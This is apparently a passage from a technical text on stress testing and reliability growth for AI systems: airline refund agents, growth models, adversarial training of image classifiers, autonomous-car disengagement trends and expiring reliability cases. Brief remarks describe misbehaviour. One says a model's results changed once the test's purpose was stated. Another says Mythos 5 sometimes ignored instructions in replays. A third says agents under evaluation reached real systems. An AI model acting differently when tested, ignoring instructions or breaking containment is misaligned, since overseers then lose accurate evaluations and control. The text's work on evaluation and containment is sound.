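A tester can't correct for the bias with a single factor, because its size and sign depend on the model and on what the test appears to be for. Comparing test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, avoids having to guess the bias. But this requires a model that people already use, so the comparison comes too late to inform the decision to release it.

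### The assumptions compared

| Assumption | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | What suffers if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same weakness causes failures under stress and in use | Training on distorted pictures helped with paintings and sculptures | Robustness to corruption barely predicted robustness to new photographs | Prediction; also discovery if the failure could never occur in use |
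| A known law links conditions to failures | Accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on many shifted datasets | Equally accurate tumour detectors scored from 50% to 95% at a new hospital | Mainly prediction |
| Stress leaves the shape of the failure-time distribution unchanged | Nearly automatic when every call has the same small, independent risk | Effects on the hazard changed during conversations | Prediction |
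| The simulator matches the world | 14 of 15 track runs of simulated-safe cases were safe | Three of eight alarms were false, and one near collision went unpredicted | Both |
| Units fail independently | Results on separate tasks were nearly independent | Copies of one model failed together on 90% of tasks where either failed | Mainly prediction; extra copies also reveal few new faults |
| The design stays fixed | A model's weights can stay the same from test to use | Attack rates changed from 60% to 0.3%, and from 0% to 32%, across versions | Both, for whatever the change affects |
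| The system does not react to being tested | Merely announcing a test made no significant difference to OpenAI's results | Stating the test's purpose changed them substantially | Both |

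## What should follow when a stress test finds a failure?

When a stress test breaks a product, engineers look for the cause, repair it and test again. The National Research Council calls this sequence "test, analyze, fix, and test". The second test shows whether the repair worked, and if it did, the product's reliability has grown. The council also warns that redesigning a product after development is far less efficient than finding the problem earlier.

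### From a failure to a repair

Suppose an agent handles refunds for an airline. In a stress test that makes its tools time out, it sometimes pays a customer twice. According to the logs, the first payment went through, but the confirmation got lost and the agent tried again. Retraining the model to be more careful might help a little. But giving each refund a number, and having the payment tool reject any number it has already processed, would prevent the duplicate payments whatever the model does.

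Pan and colleagues sort causes into four levels: a technical component, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the wider network of agents and people. One incident can involve several levels. Here, the lost confirmation is a component failure and the unchecked retry is a loop failure. A developer who looked only at the model would miss the easier repair.

Repairing a learned system can mean retraining the model, changing a rule, narrowing a permission or making deletions reversible. Pan and colleagues recommend enforcing important limits outside the model, through permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive. An instruction doesn't work when the model ignores it, as Mythos 5 sometimes did in AISI's replays.

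Repairs can also cause new failures. A programmer can often confine a repair to a few lines of code, but retraining changes weights that the model uses for many other tasks, so it can worsen answers unrelated to the original problem. Even a simple rule can have side effects. If the airline blocks any second refund within 24 hours, it will turn away a customer who has cancelled two flights. The retest should therefore include a sample of ordinary tasks as well as the case that failed.

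The retest also needs enough repetitions. If the agent paid twice in one run out of five before the repair, a single clean run afterward is very weak evidence that the repair worked, because the unrepaired agent would pass 80% of the time. It would pass fourteen runs in a row only about 4% of the time.

### How growth models track repairs

Reliability growth models use the timing of failures during testing to estimate how many faults remain. In one of the simplest, the Jelinski–Moranda model, a program starts with N faults, each of which causes failures at the same rate φ. After k repairs, the failure rate is

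φ × (N − k).

If a system has 20 faults and each causes failures at a rate of 0.01 per hour, the first failure comes after five hours on average. After ten repairs, the average wait for the next failure is ten hours, and when one fault remains it is 100 hours. An analyst estimates the number of faults left from how the gaps between failures lengthen.

*Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) lists this model's assumptions: failures are independent and equally likely, the program runs in tests as it does in production, and developers correct each fault immediately without introducing another. The last assumption is doubtful for any large program and more doubtful for a retrained machine-learning model.

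Other growth models describe the expected total number of failures over time as a curve. The curve flattens as faults run out, but it can first steepen as failures come faster, which gives it an S shape. Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, fitted such a curve to 14 days of a published failure history called IBM Entry. The fitted curve steepens throughout those 14 days and, when extended to 21 days, begins to flatten at about day 14.6. A manager who saw the extended plot might conclude that failures were slowing down, but all the data used to fit the curve come from before it begins to flatten.

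Huynh's mathematical checks can establish that a fitted curve bends, but not that the underlying failure process does. In one set of 200 simulated histories, a statistical procedure gave a definite result for the number of bends in 22 cases, and 11 of those results were wrong.

### An image classifier attacked for 30 rounds

Faddi and colleagues applied growth models to the image classifier they had tested with adversarial pictures. Zheng and colleagues describe the steps. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small colour images in ten categories. The team trained a convolutional neural network on 50,000 of them until it reached about 70% accuracy, then used the other 10,000 to make altered images.

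The team used two kinds of attack on an image classifier. The fast gradient sign method changes each pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. Projected gradient descent does this in several smaller steps. The strength of the change, ε, varied between 0 and 1. The team tested the classifier on a mixture of clean and altered images, counted its mistakes, retrained it on the mixture and attacked it again, for about 30 rounds. Faddi (2023), in *Application of reliability and resilience models to machine learning*, treats this as a game in which the attacks are chosen to maximise the number of mistakes and the retraining is meant to minimise it.

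Accuracy fell under the first attacks, then recovered and improved as retraining continued. But the number of mistakes in a round depends on both the strength of the attack and the quality of the classifier. If a model of the mistake counts left out the attack, an easy round would look like progress. The researchers therefore included covariates, which are measured conditions such as the strength of the attack, the mix of the two methods, and the learning rate (how far each retraining step moves the weights).

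The expected total of failures after t rounds is

m(t) = ω × [1 − (1 − h₁)^g₁ × (1 − h₂)^g₂ × … × (1 − hₜ)^gₜ].

Here ω is the total number of failures that endless testing would produce, and h is the chance that an unseen failure appears in a given round under baseline conditions. The exponent is g = exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …), where the x's are the covariates for that round and the β's measure their effects.

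Suppose ω is 1,000 and h is always 0.1. Two baseline rounds, with g equal to 1, produce 100 failures and then 90. If a stronger attack raises g to 2 in the second round, that round produces 171 failures, as many as the second and third baseline rounds combined (90 + 81). The covariates work rather like an acceleration factor, because they convert a harsh round into an equivalent number of ordinary ones.

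The team tried six forms of h, fitted each model to 90% of the data and predicted the other 10%. Models with covariates followed the failure counts more accurately than models without them. The two best models used a discrete Weibull and a truncated logistic form for h. The team modeled the change in accuracy from one round to the next with a separate regression, which worked best when the effect of one covariate could depend on another.

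This tests prediction only lightly, because 10% of 30 rounds is three rounds. The available covariates also included the classifier's score on the attacked images, which depends on the mistakes that the growth model is supposed to predict. A model that used this score could fit past rounds closely but would help little in forecasting the next one.

The fitted curve does not give a failure rate for ordinary use. The experimenters chose the mix of images without using an operational profile, and many of the attacks were extreme. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an attack strength (ε) of 1 can turn a black pixel white. A common limit for attacks on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03, and a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would exceed it 97% of the time.

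The growth model also assumes a limited stock of failures that testing uses up. Misclassified images don't fit this assumption, because retraining may correct one, cause an error on another, and later bring the first error back. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so the later attacks presumably altered images already used in retraining, and some of the recovery may come from the classifier memorising them.

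### When a repair costs more than the failure

Retraining a classifier on attacked images, known as adversarial training, usually makes it worse at classifying normal ones. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this cost for 186 adversarially trained classifiers published between 2018 and 2024. For 90 of them, Bunzel could find the accuracy of an ordinarily trained classifier with exactly the same architecture:

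| Images | What the attack limits | Classifiers | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Change to any one pixel | 41 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Total change to the image | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | Change to any one pixel | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | Change to any one pixel | 30 | 8.5 points |

When Bunzel included approximate matches, which brought the total to 184, only two adversarially trained classifiers beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The comparison uses published accuracies rather than pairs of models trained side by side, so other differences in training could affect the gap. For example, the true loss of accuracy is probably larger where the adversarially trained classifier had extra training data. The results also don't show how much similar training would reduce a language model's performance.

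Whether the 8.5-point loss of accuracy on unattacked images is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. The 30 ImageNet classifiers were right on 46.7% of attacked images on average. If their ordinary counterparts would get every attacked image wrong and all mistakes are equally harmful, adversarial training reduces total harm only when more than about 15% of images are attacks (8.5/(8.5 + 46.7)). If a mistake caused by an attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about one image in 550.

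A bank that checks customers' faces could plausibly meet that threshold, but an app that sorts holiday photographs probably wouldn't. The app's developer also couldn't count on other benefits, since Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation between robustness to adversarial changes and robustness to new photographs.

Pan and colleagues apply the same reasoning more generally, defining risk as roughly the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. A stress test can reveal the failure and some of its consequences, but estimating the probability requires knowledge of ordinary use. The developer doesn't need a precise estimate when the repair is easy and has few side effects, as with the numbered refunds. A rough guess may also be enough when the failure is catastrophic and the triggering condition could plausibly occur. The decision is hard when the repair takes a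 lot of work and the harm is moderate, because a wrong guess about frequency can reverse it.

### Did the cars improve on the road?

Field records can show whether reliability grows in real use. Pan and colleagues looked for reliability growth using 479 disengagements that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. As in their comparison of Waymo with Zoox, they used rates per mile instead of raw counts, because a company's mileage can change from month to month.

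For each company, they modelled the expected number of disengagements in month t as

exp(α + βt) × miles driven.

The rate per mile changes by a factor of exp(β) each month, so a negative β means reliability growth. To allow for the extra variation in some companies' monthly counts, Pan and colleagues multiplied each standard error by the square root of the ratio between the observed variance and the variance expected of independent events. This raised the standard error of Waymo's β from 0.011 to 0.016. The last column below follows from these wider errors:

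| Company | Disengagements | Monthly change in rate per mile | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 154 | −7.0% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Waymo | 224 | −2.1% | −5% to +1% |
| Zoox | 58 | +0.8% | −4% to +5% |

Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved. A fall of 7% a month compounds to a 58% fall over a year. Waymo, which already had the lowest rate of the four, may have improved slowly or not at all. Zoox drove too little for its flat trend to mean much.

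Zheng and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of the same records by Min and colleagues, who modelled individual vehicles and concluded that Waymo was also improving. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because both estimated trends for Waymo are downward. Pan and colleagues lose information by combining the data from all of a company's cars, but they account for the extra variation between months. On these records, it seems safest to treat Waymo's improvement as possible but unproven.

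Even a clear fall in the disengagement rate may not be due to repairs. The company may have moved its cars to easier routes, or its safety drivers may have become slower to take over. Engineers can investigate the cause with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), a set of records that links each failure to its cause and repair. If the records also include the software version and miles driven, the company can compare the rate on similar roads before and after a change. These disengagements are too old to show how today's cars perform, but the same method would work for agents if companies kept similar records.

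### A short screen for every version

In manufacturing, HASS screens units for defects before they leave the factory. Copies of a model are identical, so the nearest equivalent is a short stress test of each new version. The test should include cases that broke earlier versions, to check whether old faults have returned. It also needs new cases of the same kinds, because the developer may have trained the model on the old ones.

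The screen can use familiar stresses such as reworded requests and tool timeouts. For an agent that keeps notes, Pan and colleagues add tests with false or contradictory memories. Tests of capable agents also need containment, because agents under evaluation reached real systems in the July 2026 incidents.

Stress makes such a screen much quicker. Suppose an update doubles the failure rate from 2% to 4% in ordinary conditions. A tester needs about 1,100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If stress raises the two rates to 20% and 40%, about 80 runs of each are enough.

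Comparing a new version with the previous one under stress doesn't require a stress–life relationship, but it does require that the update affect failures under stress and in use in the same direction. Testing with tool timeouts may reveal that the new version retries too often, but not that it has become worse at arithmetic. A version that passes can go on to fuller testing, but passing doesn't establish that the previous version's failure rate still applies.

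Unlike HASS, the screen uses up none of the product's life, so testers can make it as harsh as they like, provided it still separates good versions from bad ones.

### A reliability case that can expire

Pan and colleagues recommend writing a reliability case before giving a system more autonomy. This document sets out what the system should do, under what conditions, what counts as a failure, and what evidence supports the claim that it is reliable. It also states when that evidence stops being valid. A case for the refund agent might look like this:

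| Part of the case | Entry | Event that makes it expire |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Refund cancelled tickets under the airline's rules | The airline also lets the agent rebook flights |
| Operating conditions | Written requests in English on the airline's website | The service opens to telephone calls |
| Definition of failure | A wrong amount, a duplicate payment or an unauthorised refund | The airline changes its refund rules |
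| Measure | Failures per 1,000 requests, grouped by severity | The logs stop counting successful requests |
| Test evidence | Results for one combination of model, prompt and tools | Any of the three changes |
| Monitoring | Weekly failure rate and share of requests passed to staff | Either rises above a stated limit |
| Known limits | No tests against organised fraud | Staff detect an organised fraud |

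The test evidence will probably go out of date most often, because results from one model version are unreliable for the next. Changes outside the system are easier to miss. If the airline starts refunding tickets it used to refuse, the agent may make more mistakes even though no developer has changed it, so whoever changes the refund rules needs to know that the case depends on them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft method for evaluating AI systems in 2026. Pan and colleagues summarise it as four stages: set objectives, build evaluations for the particular context, take measurements, and question the resulting evidence.

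When part of the case expires, the developer may not have to withdraw the system. The airline could have staff approve each refund while it repeats the affected tests. For early use, Pan and colleagues likewise advise having people confirm the agent's work and holding back irreversible actions until field use has shown that the controls work.
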